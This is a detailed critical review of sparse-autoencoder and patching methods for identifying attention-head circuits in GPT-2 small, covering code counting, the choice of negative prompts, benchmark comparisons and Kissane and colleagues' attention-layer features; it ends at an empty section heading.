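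O'Neill and Bui attribute the results to whether the circuit stays active. After "1501 to the year 15", the model still has to find a number above 01, so the circuit probably stays active. After "1523 to the year 14", no completion makes sense, so the circuit probably switches off. They didn't check either claim by examining what the circuit's heads do on these prompts.

There are other plausible explanations. In the start-year-01 set, the year never varies, while the positive prompts use start years from 02 to 98, so any head whose output depends on the year can collect positive-only codes, whether or not it belongs to the circuit. Changing the century might also work best because the SAE responds more to centuries than to years. In a separate analysis of greater-than prompts, O'Neill and Bui found that an SAE's features separated the centuries almost perfectly, while the pattern for years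 was much noisier.

The earlier-century prompts also remove the repeated century that lets an induction head find the start year. That alone could deprive the circuit of its input, whether or not the completion makes sense.

The negatives in the other two tasks also remove repetition. The IOI negatives remove a repeated name, and the docstring negatives replace `page` and `names` in the description with `image` and `update`, which no longer match the function's arguments. In all three tasks, a head that detects repeated tokens in any text would therefore respond differently to the positive and negative prompts. Such heads do belong to the IOI and greater-than circuits, so flagging them isn't a mistake. But their codes might indicate only that something repeats, with no special connection to names or years. Negatives that kept some repetition would help to show whether that connection exists.

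The result for unrelated text supports choosing negative prompts carefully. If a head shares no codes between the unrelated text and the positive prompts, its score is the number of different codes it uses on the positive prompts. The lower AUC with unrelated text suggests that the usual score measures more than that number.

O'Neill and Bui say little about the re-randomised prompts, which are arguably the most informative of the five. If these are fresh positive prompts, as the description suggests, the model can do the task on both sets, and any codes that appear only in the positive set are due to chance. A high AUC from this comparison would mean the method can find circuit heads without any contrast in the task, presumably because those heads have more varied outputs. The earlier-century prompts gave better results, but the size of the gap matters more than the ranking.

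O'Neill and Bui also judge the five kinds of negative prompt by agreement with a known circuit, which is a problem. Someone who tries several kinds and keeps the one with the highest AUC will get an inflated score, and that choice may not suit other tasks. A new task has no known circuit to guide the choice. One can check that the model no longer favours a particular answer, but the name-mover heads suggest that parts of a circuit can stay active even then.

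The greater-than result isn't circular in the way the IOI result partly is. Hanna and colleagues used start year 01 for their own corrupted prompts, so start year 01 should have performed best if matching the reference circuit's contrast were all that mattered.

### Corrupted prompts in activation patching

Researchers who use activation patching face the same choice. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which studies multiple-choice questions, says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content.

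Zhang and Nanda showed that the choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads are detected in IOI. They patched one head at a time over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they changed the second occurrence of the repeated name to the other name, they detected only one of the three name-mover heads, measured by logit difference. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every version of the method detected all three. They suggest that changing the second occurrence traces which name is the answer and where it stands, while changing the first two names traces where the model processes the names themselves. O'Neill and Bui's negatives also change only the second occurrence, though to a new name.

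Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt and what each one traces. Swapping in a third name traces features specific to IOI, such as the fact that a name occurs twice. Changing all the names is better for finding and confirming every relevant component. They recommend small changes for exploring what individual components do and broad changes for confirming a whole circuit. By this standard, O'Neill and Bui's IOI negatives suit exploration, and a list of heads found with them is likely to be incomplete.

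Activation patching and code counting need different kinds of second prompt. For patching, Zhang and Nanda recommend a corrupted prompt that is itself a normal example of the task with another answer, like "The Colosseum is in" for "The Eiffel Tower is in". The circuit runs on both prompts, and only the information in it changes. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise note that replacing activations with ones from another prompt is usually more realistic, although it requires suitable pairs. Code counting can't use pairs in which the model does the task on both prompts, because the same codes should then occur on both, as with the re-randomised years. It needs prompts on which the circuit is off, and it's harder to know what a model is doing on those.

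Patching is also less sensitive to irrelevant differences between prompts. If a head responds to a new name but the response doesn't affect the answer, patching that head will change little. Code counting doesn't filter out such responses, because it scores heads by the difference in codes.

### Subtraction in brain imaging

Comparing positive and negative prompts has the same design as cognitive subtraction, a method neuroscientists have argued over for decades. In cognitive subtraction, a researcher scans people's brains during two tasks and looks for regions that are more active during one of them. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* explains that the two tasks should have similar inputs and responses, such as looking at a picture and pressing a button, and differ only in the mental process in between.

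According to *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies*, the main assumption behind subtraction is pure insertion. It holds that mental processes are separable and, to a first approximation, don't influence each other, so a process can be added to a task without changing the rest. For IOI, pure insertion would mean that repeating a name adds some computation without changing what the other heads do. The name-mover heads are a clear exception, since they run whether or not a name repeats but attend differently when one does.

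Transformers have one advantage over brains here: a head's output can't depend on later tokens, so we know exactly where two prompts can begin to affect the heads differently. After that point, the assumption of pure insertion is hard to justify, because later heads' inputs include earlier heads' outputs.

Subtraction can also hide a process that both tasks need. *Task-General Efficiency of Evidence Accumulation as a Computationally Defined Neurocognitive Trait* gives an example from the go/no-go task, in which people respond to some signals and hold back on others. People's efficiency at gathering evidence on the trials where they had to hold back correlated strongly (0.73) with their efficiency on the other trials. A single shared ability seemed to explain most of the performance on both, and subtracting one from the other would remove it. Comparing positive and negative prompts can likewise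 hide heads that work on both.

Even a real difference supports only a limited conclusion. *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* points out that subtraction shows a brain region is active during a mental process, but this isn't enough to infer the process from the activity.

Subtraction sometimes gets the right answer. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* describes a patient, JB, whose selective memory deficits and brain damage are consistent with a separate system for holding speech sounds in short-term memory. The paper concludes that subtraction works at least for this system and leaves open whether it works for others, such as processing meaning. It bases this conclusion on scans of healthy people combined with evidence from brain damage. The closest equivalent to brain damage in a language model is ablation.

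Neuroscientists also use better comparisons. They can use several control tasks, since a region that stands out against all of them is more likely to be specific to the task of interest. They can also vary two things at once and look for an interaction. For IOI, one could vary both which name is repeated and how the prompt ends, with half the prompts ending in "gave the model to" and half in "gave the model a", where the next word should be a thing. A head that distinguishes "Elon" from "Andrej" equally well with either ending probably responds to repetition in general. If it does so only when the prompt ends in "to", its output is more closely tied to choosing the recipient.

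## How well does code counting recover known circuits?

In 2024, O'Neill and Bui tested how closely code counting's ranking of heads matched the reference circuits for IOI, greater-than and docstring. They compared it with three older methods, ACDC, head importance score for pruning (HISP) and subnetwork probing (SP), using scores from the paper that introduced ACDC. HISP uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the model's performance is to each head's output. SP learns a mask that switches off as many components as it can without hurting performance.

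The table gives ROC AUCs for the single-head and pair versions. The fixed settings use the 200-feature SAE on every task. The ± values are standard deviations over five runs.

| Version and task | Code counting, fixed settings | Best baseline | Lead in standard deviations | Code counting, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single heads, IOI | 0.853 ± 0.016 | 0.797 (SP) | 3.5 | 0.854 |
| Single heads, greater-than | 0.832 ± 0.058 | 0.811 (SP) | 0.4 | 0.821 |
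| Single heads, docstring | 0.915 ± 0.014 | 0.941 (SP) | −1.9 | 0.945 |
| Pairs, IOI | 0.840 ± 0.016 | 0.836 (HISP) | 0.3 | 0.863 |
| Pairs, greater-than | 0.856 ± 0.021 | 0.812 (SP) | 2.1 | 0.963 |
| Pairs, docstring | 0.914 ± 0.020 | 0.972 (ACDC) | −2.9 | 0.974 |

All of code counting's scores are far above chance, so the codes clearly carry information about which heads are in these circuits. It is less clear whether they carry more than the older methods' scores do. With fixed settings, code counting leads by more than the spread between runs for single heads on IOI and for pairs on greater-than. Its other two leads are well within the spread, and on docstring it trails for both single heads and pairs.

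The circuits are also small, so the AUC is sensitive to the ranking of a few heads. Each head in the IOI circuit contributes 1/26 of the AUC, or about 0.04, so moving three heads from the middle of the ranking to the top would produce the lead of 0.056. For greater-than, a single head contributes about 0.11, which is more than either lead on that task.

The best settings come from a search for the closest agreement with the reference circuit, so these scores show how well the method can do when that circuit is already known. On docstring, the method narrowly beats the best baseline with this tuning but loses to it without. The fixed settings aren't completely independent of the reference circuits either, because O'Neill and Bui used the same circuits to compare numbers of training prompts, kinds of negative prompts and ways of applying softmax.

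O'Neill and Bui nonetheless claim that code counting beats all three methods on every task, except for ACDC's pair-level result on docstring. They base this on a chart that averages each baseline's scores over two ways of measuring performance, which can understate how well a baseline does with the better one.

I think robustness is a better argument for code counting than these leads. The baselines can fail badly if the user picks the wrong kind of ablation. Replacing activations with zeros instead of with activations from other prompts lowers SP's AUC on docstring from 0.941 to 0.398, and ACDC's on IOI from 0.777 to 0.424. Code counting doesn't require this choice, although the user still has to choose the negative prompts.

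Code counting also takes only seconds on GPT-2 small, while ACDC takes hours. O'Neill and Bui report that it takes less than a minute on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, but they don't report its accuracy on that model. A newer method, edge attribution patching (EAP), is similarly fast because it uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of patching every connection, which takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. Code counting is therefore faster than ACDC, but not faster than intervention-based methods in general.

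### The size of the predicted circuits

At the threshold that gives the best F1 score, code counting flags 40 heads for IOI, while the reference circuit has 26. Its precision (the share of flagged heads that belong to the circuit) is therefore at most 26/40, or 65%.

The result for greater-than is much worse. Code counting flags 29 heads, and O'Neill and Bui count nine in the reference circuit, so precision can't exceed 31%. Hanna and colleagues' circuit, described earlier, has only seven heads that pass on the start year, which would lower the limit to 24%.

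F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged heads, divided by the number of flagged heads plus the number of reference heads. For the greater-than task, a list of 29 heads that includes all nine reference heads scores 18/38, or 0.47. The nine top-ranked heads alone would beat this if five of them were correct, since 10/18 is 0.56. So if O'Neill and Bui's search tried every cutoff, and ignoring ties, at most four of the nine top-ranked heads are in the reference circuit, which is a rather poor shortlist for a ranking with an AUC of 0.83.

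### Does the model still work with only the flagged heads?

O'Neill and Bui also tested whether the flagged heads can do the task without the others. They kept the normal outputs of the flagged heads and replaced those of all other heads with outputs from corrupted prompts. They corrupted the IOI prompts by swapping the repeated name, and the greater-than prompts by changing the start year to 01. They measured performance on greater-than as the probability the model gives to years after the start year minus the probability it gives to the rest.

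| Heads left intact | IOI: heads | IOI: logit difference | Greater-than: heads | Greater-than: probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 144 | 3.55 | 144 | 76.96% |
| Reference circuit | 26 | 4.11 | 9 | 71.30% |
| Flagged heads | 40 | 3.62 | 29 | 76.54% |
| Random set | 40 | −2.23 | 29 | −37.91% |
| None | 0 | −3.55 | 0 | −40.32% |

The flagged heads restore nearly all of the model's performance on both tasks, which is good evidence that the lists contain enough of the right heads. But this evidence comes from patching rather than from the codes alone, so a researcher who wants the same assurance on a new task has to do the patching too.

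The test also evaluates each list as a whole, so a list passes as long as it includes the heads that matter. On the greater-than task, the nine reference heads recover 95% of the gap between leaving no heads intact and leaving all of them intact, and the 29 flagged heads recover 99.6%. Many of the flagged heads could therefore be doing nothing useful.

The random sets are a weak comparison. O'Neill and Bui call them "random complement" circuits, which suggests that they drew them from the heads outside the flagged set. If so, the random sets would lack most of the heads known to matter, and they would be easier to beat than sets drawn from all 144 heads. (The tables give −2.23 for the random IOI sets, while the text gives −1.97.)

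O'Neill and Bui's IOI circuit has a logit difference of 3.62, which is much closer to the full model's 3.55 than the reference circuit's 4.11. Their circuit is therefore better if the aim is to reproduce what the model does, although they say it does slightly worse because its logit difference is lower. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers often confuse matching the full model with finding components that help performance, and they score the two separately.

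The reference circuit's result depends a lot on the ablation method. It kept 87% of the logit difference in Wang and colleagues' test, which replaced the missing outputs with averages, but here it exceeds the full model. A half-point gap between two circuits is hard to interpret when changing the ablation method can change the result by more than that.

O'Neill and Bui also restored heads one by one in order of their scores and compared the result with EAP. Code counting recovered performance at least as quickly as EAP on both tasks. They don't give an AUC for EAP and leave a fuller comparison to future work.

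### Heads that the methods disagree about

Code counting finds both negative name-mover heads in the IOI circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, and one of the two previous-token heads, 2.2. ACDC finds these kinds of heads only with a very low threshold, at which it also includes many irrelevant heads. O'Neill and Bui consider this a key advantage of their method.

Finding the negative name-movers is impressive because a method that looks only for heads that help the right answer would miss them. But code counting also selects at least 14 heads outside the reference circuit. A fair comparison would limit both methods to the same number of heads and check which finds the negative name-movers.

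The most doubtful cases on the greater-than task are several heads in layers 10 and 11. They aren't in the reference circuit, where MLPs do the work in the late layers. O'Neill and Bui suggest that these heads might only appear to do the MLPs' job because the method doesn't cover MLPs, or that they might make some real contribution.

A late head could easily be flagged without contributing, because by layer 10 the residual stream contains the outputs of the earlier heads and MLPs, and the head might just copy some of them. We can't tell from the patching test whether this is happening, because the test left all the flagged heads intact together.

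On the docstring task, code counting leaves out heads 0.2 and 0.4, which the reference circuit includes. The researchers who introduced ACDC later concluded, partly from manual inspection, that these two heads aren't relevant to the task. O'Neill and Bui take the agreement as a sign that their method is reliable. It is weak evidence for that, because a method that leaves out many heads will sometimes leave out the right two by luck.

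### How good is the answer key?

The docstring heads show that a reference circuit can contain mistakes, and a method that avoids those mistakes scores lower as a result. O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that circuits found by hand may be incomplete or include connections that correlate with the behaviour without causing it.

IOI has a larger problem, since eight of its 26 heads are backup heads that Wang and colleagues included using an arbitrary cutoff. A method that ranked the other 18 heads above everything else and the backup heads at random would have an AUC of (18 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/26, or about 0.85. Code counting gets almost exactly this, so its errors might all come from which heads the reference circuit includes.

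Code counting must rank some heads from outside the circuit above some of the circuit's 18 main heads, because the search for the best F1 chose a list of 40 heads. If the 18 had ranked first, flagging only them would have given an F1 of 36/44, or 0.82. A list of 40 heads can't do better than 52/66, or 0.79, so the search would have chosen 18 heads instead. O'Neill and Bui don't give separate AUCs for the different classes of heads, which would show where the method does well.

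A circuit's boundary also depends on how much of the behaviour one wants to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), for example, keeps enough connections to reach 90% of the total attribution score on IOI. A lower percentage would give a smaller circuit, and either would be valid.

An AUC against a reference circuit is best read as a measure of how well a method agrees with one group's decisions about which heads to include. Code counting agrees with them far better than chance, but small differences in AUC between methods don't mean much.

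### Compiled models and induction

One way to avoid the problem is to use a model whose circuit is known for certain. O'Neill and Bui used a tool called Tracr to compile small transformers from four known programs, which reverse a list, sort a list, sort a list by how often each item occurs, and compute what fraction of the previous tokens match a given one. Code counting achieved an AUC of 1.0 on all four.

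This is much weaker evidence than it sounds because of how O'Neill and Bui made the negative examples. They corrupted the heads' internal vectors, setting a query, key or value vector to zero if its compiled weight matrix had any nonzero entries, and adding random noise if the matrix was all zeros.

A working part has the same zero vector on every negative example and gets a single code there. On positive examples its vectors vary, so it can get many codes. An idle part has a zero vector on every positive example and noise on the negative ones, so it can have at most one positive-only code.

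A working part outranks every idle part as soon as it has two positive-only codes. Counting the codes on the positive examples alone would give the same perfect ranking. O'Neill and Bui concede that the task is relatively simple, but the problem is that their negative examples zero the parts the method is supposed to find.

O'Neill and Bui also tested induction, for which they had no reference circuit. The positive examples were ten random tokens followed by the same ten again, and the negative examples were ten random tokens followed by ten new ones. In a small model without MLPs, they set all unflagged heads to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved. The predictions were almost unchanged once the method flagged 12 to 15 heads. O'Neill and Bui take this to show that the method is good at leaving out unimportant heads.

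But the model has two layers with apparently eight heads each. Keeping 12 to 15 of the 16 heads leaves at least three quarters of them in place, so it's no surprise that the predictions barely changed.

They then repeated the test on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and OPT-125M, which each have 144 heads. As they restored more heads, performance on the repeated tokens recovered at a similar rate in all three models. This is some evidence that the method isn't limited to GPT-2, but it doesn't show which of the restored heads were necessary.

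### Newer benchmarks

A search found no independent replications of these results. Later papers, including *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), cite O'Neill and Bui, but the main circuit-finding comparisons of 2025 and 2026 don't include code counting.

The largest of these is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. MIB mostly tests a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring what share of the model's performance remains, rather than by comparing it with a reference circuit. It repeats this for circuits of different sizes. One of its scores, the circuit-model distance, is the average gap between the circuit's performance and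 the full model's across these sizes, where 0 is a perfect match at every size.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do IOI with a known circuit, which let them calculate an AUC over connections. The table shows some of their results.

| Method | Distance on IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | AUC on the model with a known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.28 |
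| EAP | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (activations) | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Integrated gradients improve the linear approximation in edge attribution patching (EAP) by taking several steps between the normal and corrupted activations. The information flow routes method includes a connection if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input, without using interventions.

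Code counting shares a feature with each of the last two methods, since it scores whole heads and doesn't intervene. Both methods did much worse than EAP on GPT-2 small, partly because of how MIB measures circuit size. It counts including a component as including all of its outgoing connections, so a list of heads looks large even if every head on it belongs in the circuit. These results don't test code counting, but they give little reason to expect it to beat EAP on MIB.

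A method that does well on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit won't necessarily do well elsewhere. Exact patching beat every other method on that circuit but did worse than random scores on the model with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the poor result might be partly due to the method's long run time, which forced them to use fewer examples. The same caution applies to the 2024 evaluation, since two of its three circuits come from GPT-2 small.

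Code counting should be testable on MIB, because the benchmark accepts a list of importance scores for components. Someone would have to write new negative prompts, since MIB's corrupted prompts have correct answers of their own. They would also need to use models besides GPT-2 small, which scores 92% on IOI but at most 10% on each of the other tasks.

Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track of a 2025 competition based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several methods or filtering out unstable connections worked well. One team recalculated its scores on resampled data and dropped connections whose effect switched between positive and negative. Similarly, recounting codes on resampled prompts and dropping heads whose scores vary widely might remove some of the false alarms in code counting.

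Other recent methods also avoid patching. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) screens heads using the spectra of their activations. CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduced, predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components. Given a matrix $X$ of recorded activations, it looks for a matrix of connection strengths $A$ that minimises

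$$\lVert X - A^{\top} X \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the prediction error, and the other term pushes weak connections to zero, much like the sparsity penalty in an SAE. CircuitLasso allows only connections that run forwards through the model. The connections that remain form the predicted circuit.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 small transformers with known circuits from a collection called InterpBench. CircuitLasso's circuits differed from the correct ones by 3.16 connections on average, compared with 2.98 for EAP with integrated gradients and 3.61 for plain EAP. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per model, while EAP took 49 seconds with integrated gradients and 34 without. Yin and colleagues didn't compare CircuitLasso with code counting.

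CircuitLasso's results make it more plausible that one can find circuits from recorded activations alone, at least in small models built for the purpose. Yin and colleagues warn against reading the method's connection strengths as exact causal effects. When they applied it to SAE features in GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". They call this a spurious correlation, probably because the two often occur in the same sentences.

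## How do autoencoders trained on whole attention layers link features to heads?

O'Neill and Bui train a new SAE for each task and keep one number per head and prompt. In June 2024, Kissane and colleagues published the other main approach, which trains one large SAE per attention layer on ordinary text and reuses it for any task. Each feature describes the whole layer, so the researcher must then work out which heads produce it.

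| | O'Neill and Bui | Kissane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One head's output, averaged over a prompt | All heads of a layer at one token |
| Training data | 1,440 vectors from ten task prompts | At least hundreds of millions of vectors from web text |
| Features in GPT-2 small | 200, shared by all layers | 24,576 per layer (49,152 in layers 5 and 7) |
| What the researcher reads | The most active feature | Every active feature, about 3 to 21 on average |
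| Training time | Seconds | Overnight for each layer |

The SAE's input comes from $r$, the mixture of values that each head computes before the matrix $W_O$ turns it into the head output. In GPT-2 small, $r$ has 64 numbers per head. Kissane and colleagues join the 12 vectors of a layer end to end into one vector of 768 numbers, so the first 64 always belong to head 0, the next 64 to head 1, and so on. They expect that an SAE trained on the layer's final output would find the same features, because $W_O$ is linear. But that output is a sum over heads, so a feature's direction wouldn't show which head it came from.

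They trained the SAE on the heads' joined outputs, rather than training one SAE per head, so that it could learn features that several heads produce together.

To check the SAEs, the researchers replaced each layer's output with its reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. On a scale where zeroing the layer scores 0% and leaving it unchanged scores 100%, the reconstructions scored 76% to 99%. Zeroing a layer is a harsh baseline, which inflates these scores. Two of the researchers also judged 30 random features per layer and found a clear meaning for 60% to 97% of them.

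### Crediting heads for a feature

Kissane and colleagues use two formulas to divide a feature among the heads. One uses only the SAE's weights. Let $d_i$ be the direction of feature $i$ in the decoder, and $d_{i,k}$ the slice of it that belongs to head $k$. The head's share of the feature is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

$$\text{share}_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert_2}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert_2}$$

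The other formula applies to a particular token. Before ReLU, and leaving out constants, the strength of a feature is the dot product of the encoder's weights $w_i$ with the joined vector. A dot product is a sum, so it splits into one term per head:

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = w_{i,1} \cdot r_1 + w_{i,2} \cdot r_2 + \dots + w_{i,12} \cdot r_{12}$$

Suppose a layer has two heads that each output two numbers, and a feature has the direction (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8). Head 1's slice has length 0.6 and head 2's has length 0.8, so their shares are 43% and 57%. Suppose also that the encoder uses the same weights, and that on some token head 1 outputs (5, 1) and head 2 outputs (2, 0.5). Head 1 contributes 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 and head 2 contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Head 1 accounts for 88% of the feature's strength on this token, although head 2 has the larger share of the feature's weights.

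The shares are also only a proxy for how strongly each head writes the feature. They measure the slices before $W_O$, which can enlarge one head's contribution and shrink another's.

Kissane and colleagues tested the shares on a two-layer model in which head 1.6 was known to do induction. They took the 586 features for which head 1.6 had a share of at least 60% and checked whether each was active when a pair of tokens recurred but not when the pair first appeared. By this test, 450 of the 586 behaved like induction features, compared with 3 of 500 features for which head 1.6 had a share below 10%. Large shares therefore seem to pick out features that match the head's function, at least when that function is this clear.

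The second formula can go one step further. Since $r_k$ is a weighted sum of values from earlier tokens, each head's term splits into one part per token:

$$w_{i,k} \cdot r_k = \sum_j A^{(k)}_j \,\bigl(w_{i,k} \cdot v^{(k)}_j\bigr)$$

Here $A^{(k)}_j$ is the weight that head $k$ gives to token $j$. In the two-layer model, for example, one feature is active in questions that begin with "Which" and raises the logit of the question mark. Three heads each account for more than 10% of the variation in its strength, so no single head computes it. Although several heads move the information, most of it comes from the "Which" tokens, which account for more than half of the variation, and for over 95% when the feature is strongly active.

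Both formulas show what produces a feature but not how the feature affects the rest of the model. A head could produce most of a feature that no later part of the model uses.

### What 144 heads do

Kissane and colleagues also used the shares to choose which ten features to inspect for each head in their survey of GPT-2 small. In 14 heads, all ten features seemed related. Another 8 heads had only one or two exceptions, and 4 had features in exactly two groups. The other 118 were more mixed.

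The estimate that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic includes the eight near misses. Counting them as single-role heads would lower it to about 85%. The estimate also depends on how broadly a role is defined. All ten features of head 5.10 track what a passage is about, but the annotator classified the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated. One could equally say that its single role is to track context.

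The survey's findings match earlier research on several heads in the IOI circuit. All the features inspected for head 4.11 suggested a previous-token head, and eight of the ten for head 3.0 suggested a duplicate-token head. However, choosing the features with the largest shares favours those that a head produces more or less alone, so the survey mostly misses work that several heads do together.

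The ablation test linked head 10.2 to both copying digits and completing web addresses, so the label "name-mover" would poorly describe what the head does on most text. The test compared head 10.2 only with the other 11 heads in layer 10, so it doesn't show how much the head matters relative to heads in other layers.

### Two kinds of induction head

The features also revealed a difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5, which researchers had both labeled induction heads. Many of 5.1's top features were active only when at least the last two tokens had appeared together earlier in the text. Such a head would continue "A B C ... A B" with C but would do much less after a single repeated token. Kissane and colleagues call this long-prefix induction.

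They then tested the idea without the SAE, using sequences of random tokens with repeated stretches of various lengths. They measured each head's induction score, its average attention to the token that induction would predict next. Head 5.1's score rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once the repeated stretch had at least two tokens, while head 5.5 already scored 0.7 with one token.

They also took real examples of long-prefix induction from web text and replaced one of the repeated tokens, so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1 almost stopped doing induction, with its score falling from 0.55 to 0.05, whereas head 5.5 continued and scored 0.43. This is convincing because both heads were tested with the same change to the same text.

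The difference may also explain why Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit contains head 5.5 but not head 5.1. In the Elon sentence, "When" comes before the first "Elon" and a comma before the second, so only one token repeats. The greater-than prompt repeats all of "the year 17", so head 5.1 should be more active there.

### The position signal in IOI

Wang and colleagues had shown that the S-inhibition heads carry information about the position of the repeated name, but they didn't know how the model represents position. Kissane and colleagues found that it uses neither the name's place in the sentence nor the distance between its two occurrences.

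The researchers began with layer 5, which contains induction heads, at the second occurrence of the repeated name. They wrote the layer's output as a sum of features plus an error term, the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. They set each feature to zero in turn and measured the change in the logit difference. Hundreds of features were active at that token on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. Removing the error term had little effect by comparison. The same three features stood out when the researchers removed them only from the values of the S-inhibition heads, the route that Wang and colleagues' account predicts.

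Kissane and colleagues interpreted the three features by looking at other text that activated them. All three responded to repeated tokens, depending on where the earlier occurrence was relative to the word "and". Two responded when the earlier occurrence came just before "and", as the first "Elon" does in "When Elon and Sam". The third responded when it came just after, as it would in "When Sam and Elon". All three seem to come mainly from head 5.5. Someone who looked only at the head's attention would probably say it was doing induction in both kinds of sentence and miss the difference.

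The researchers again checked the hypothesis without the SAE, by replacing the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second occurrence with outputs from altered prompts. In one test, they changed all the names and added text at the start and between the two occurrences. This disrupted the identity, position and distance of the names, but the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zeroing the outputs gives 0%.

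In the other test, they changed only the word "and". With "alongside" in its place, the model kept just 43.6%. Other replacements gave similar results:

| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| plus | 67.8% |
| with | 46.9% |
| alongside | 43.6% |
| a comma | 34.5% |
| besides | 33.2% |
| including | 28.9% |

Changing one small word does far more damage than changing almost everything else. This rules out the idea that the model simply counts names or measures distances in these sentences.

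The claim that "and" alone determines the signal is probably too strong, though. When "and" was replaced with "plus", the replacement closest in meaning, the model kept two thirds of the logit difference, so other connecting words may also help determine the signal. In layer 3, Kissane and colleagues also found a feature for repeated tokens that had previously come before either "and" or "or". Since IOI prompts always join the names with "and", the study can't show how the model tracks position in sentences without such a word.

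It would be hard to reach this hypothesis from O'Neill and Bui's codes, because their SAE learns from ten prompts that contain "and" in much the same place. Nothing in that data separates a feature for a repeated name from one for a repeated name next to "and". The large SAE takes much more compute to train, but a wide range of other text helps to show what its features respond to.

### Why there was no complete feature circuit

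Kissane and colleagues couldn't trace the rest of the IOI circuit in the same way. When they replaced one layer's output at a time with its reconstruction, the average logit difference stayed near its normal value for layers 1 to 6 and fell noticeably for layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose for the later layers, but the model's overall predictions then differed greatly from the originals.

The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and the name-movers are in layers 9 to 11. The SAEs therefore failed on the heads that select and output the answer. The researchers suspect that the late-layer SAEs lack features for the negative name-mover heads, which would remove those heads' contribution and explain why the logit difference rose.

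They also suggest a more general reason. Middle layers may mostly contain broad features such as "this token is a repeat", while late layers contain a separate feature for each name that could come next. Each name feature would be rare in web text, so an SAE trained on that text would have few chances to learn it. An SAE trained on IOI prompts has many more chances, since its training data contains little except names. It is therefore worth checking that either kind of SAE reconstructs activations well on the task's own prompts before relying on it.

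### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. To deal with poor reconstruction, they treated each error term, as well as each feature, as a component that could belong to a circuit.

They selected components by their estimated effect on the answer. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", for instance, the measure $m$ could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A component's indirect effect is the change in $m$ when its activation $a$ on the clean prompt takes the value it has on the other prompt. Calculating this for every feature would take too many runs, so they used a linear approximation like the one in EAP:

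$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

If a feature's strength falls from 2 to 0.5 and $m$ rises by 0.4 per unit of strength, the estimated effect on $m$ is −0.6. In practice, they used integrated gradients, with ten steps between the two activations.

Marks and colleagues tested the method on choosing singular or plural verbs. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. They note that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because each error term is a whole vector that can carry a lot of information. Removing the residual stream error terms severely damaged the circuits, while removing those for attention and MLPs did less harm. They measured performance only from layer 2 onwards, since features in the earliest layers often respond to specific words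 that may not recur in new sentences.

The circuit they interpreted by hand was much less complete, with 86 components that accounted for only 21% of the model's performance. Its features work together in a sensible way. Some detect whether the subject is singular, others detect the start of a phrase or clause that separates subject and verb, and others promote the matching verb form. But a circuit small enough to interpret by hand may leave out most of what the model does.

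A different experiment gives better evidence that people can interpret these features correctly, at least well enough to predict what removing them will do. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise professions on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, then removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its accuracy on gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

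These SAEs are trained on the attention layer's output after $W_O$, so their decoder weights don't show which heads a feature comes from. One could still split a feature's strength on a given token by head, because the layer's output is a sum of head outputs. But the circuits are made of features and don't directly identify heads.

A later attempt to replicate the gradient-based method on GPT-2 small had a negative result. It tested whether the features explained the model's next token on single prompts with no contrasting partner, such as "To be or not to be, that is the", and didn't repeat the tests on verbs. The most influential late feature matched the model's top prediction on only two of five prompts. Even on those two, the features that fed into it had no clear meaning or seemed to concern casual exclamations.

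Five prompts are too few to support a general conclusion, and the standard was higher than the one Marks and colleagues used. A set of features can preserve a model's performance without making it clear why the model predicts a word. In the same project, removing features with a clear meaning usually had the expected effects, which suggests that the individual features were more reliable than the circuits built from them.

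### Features that several heads share

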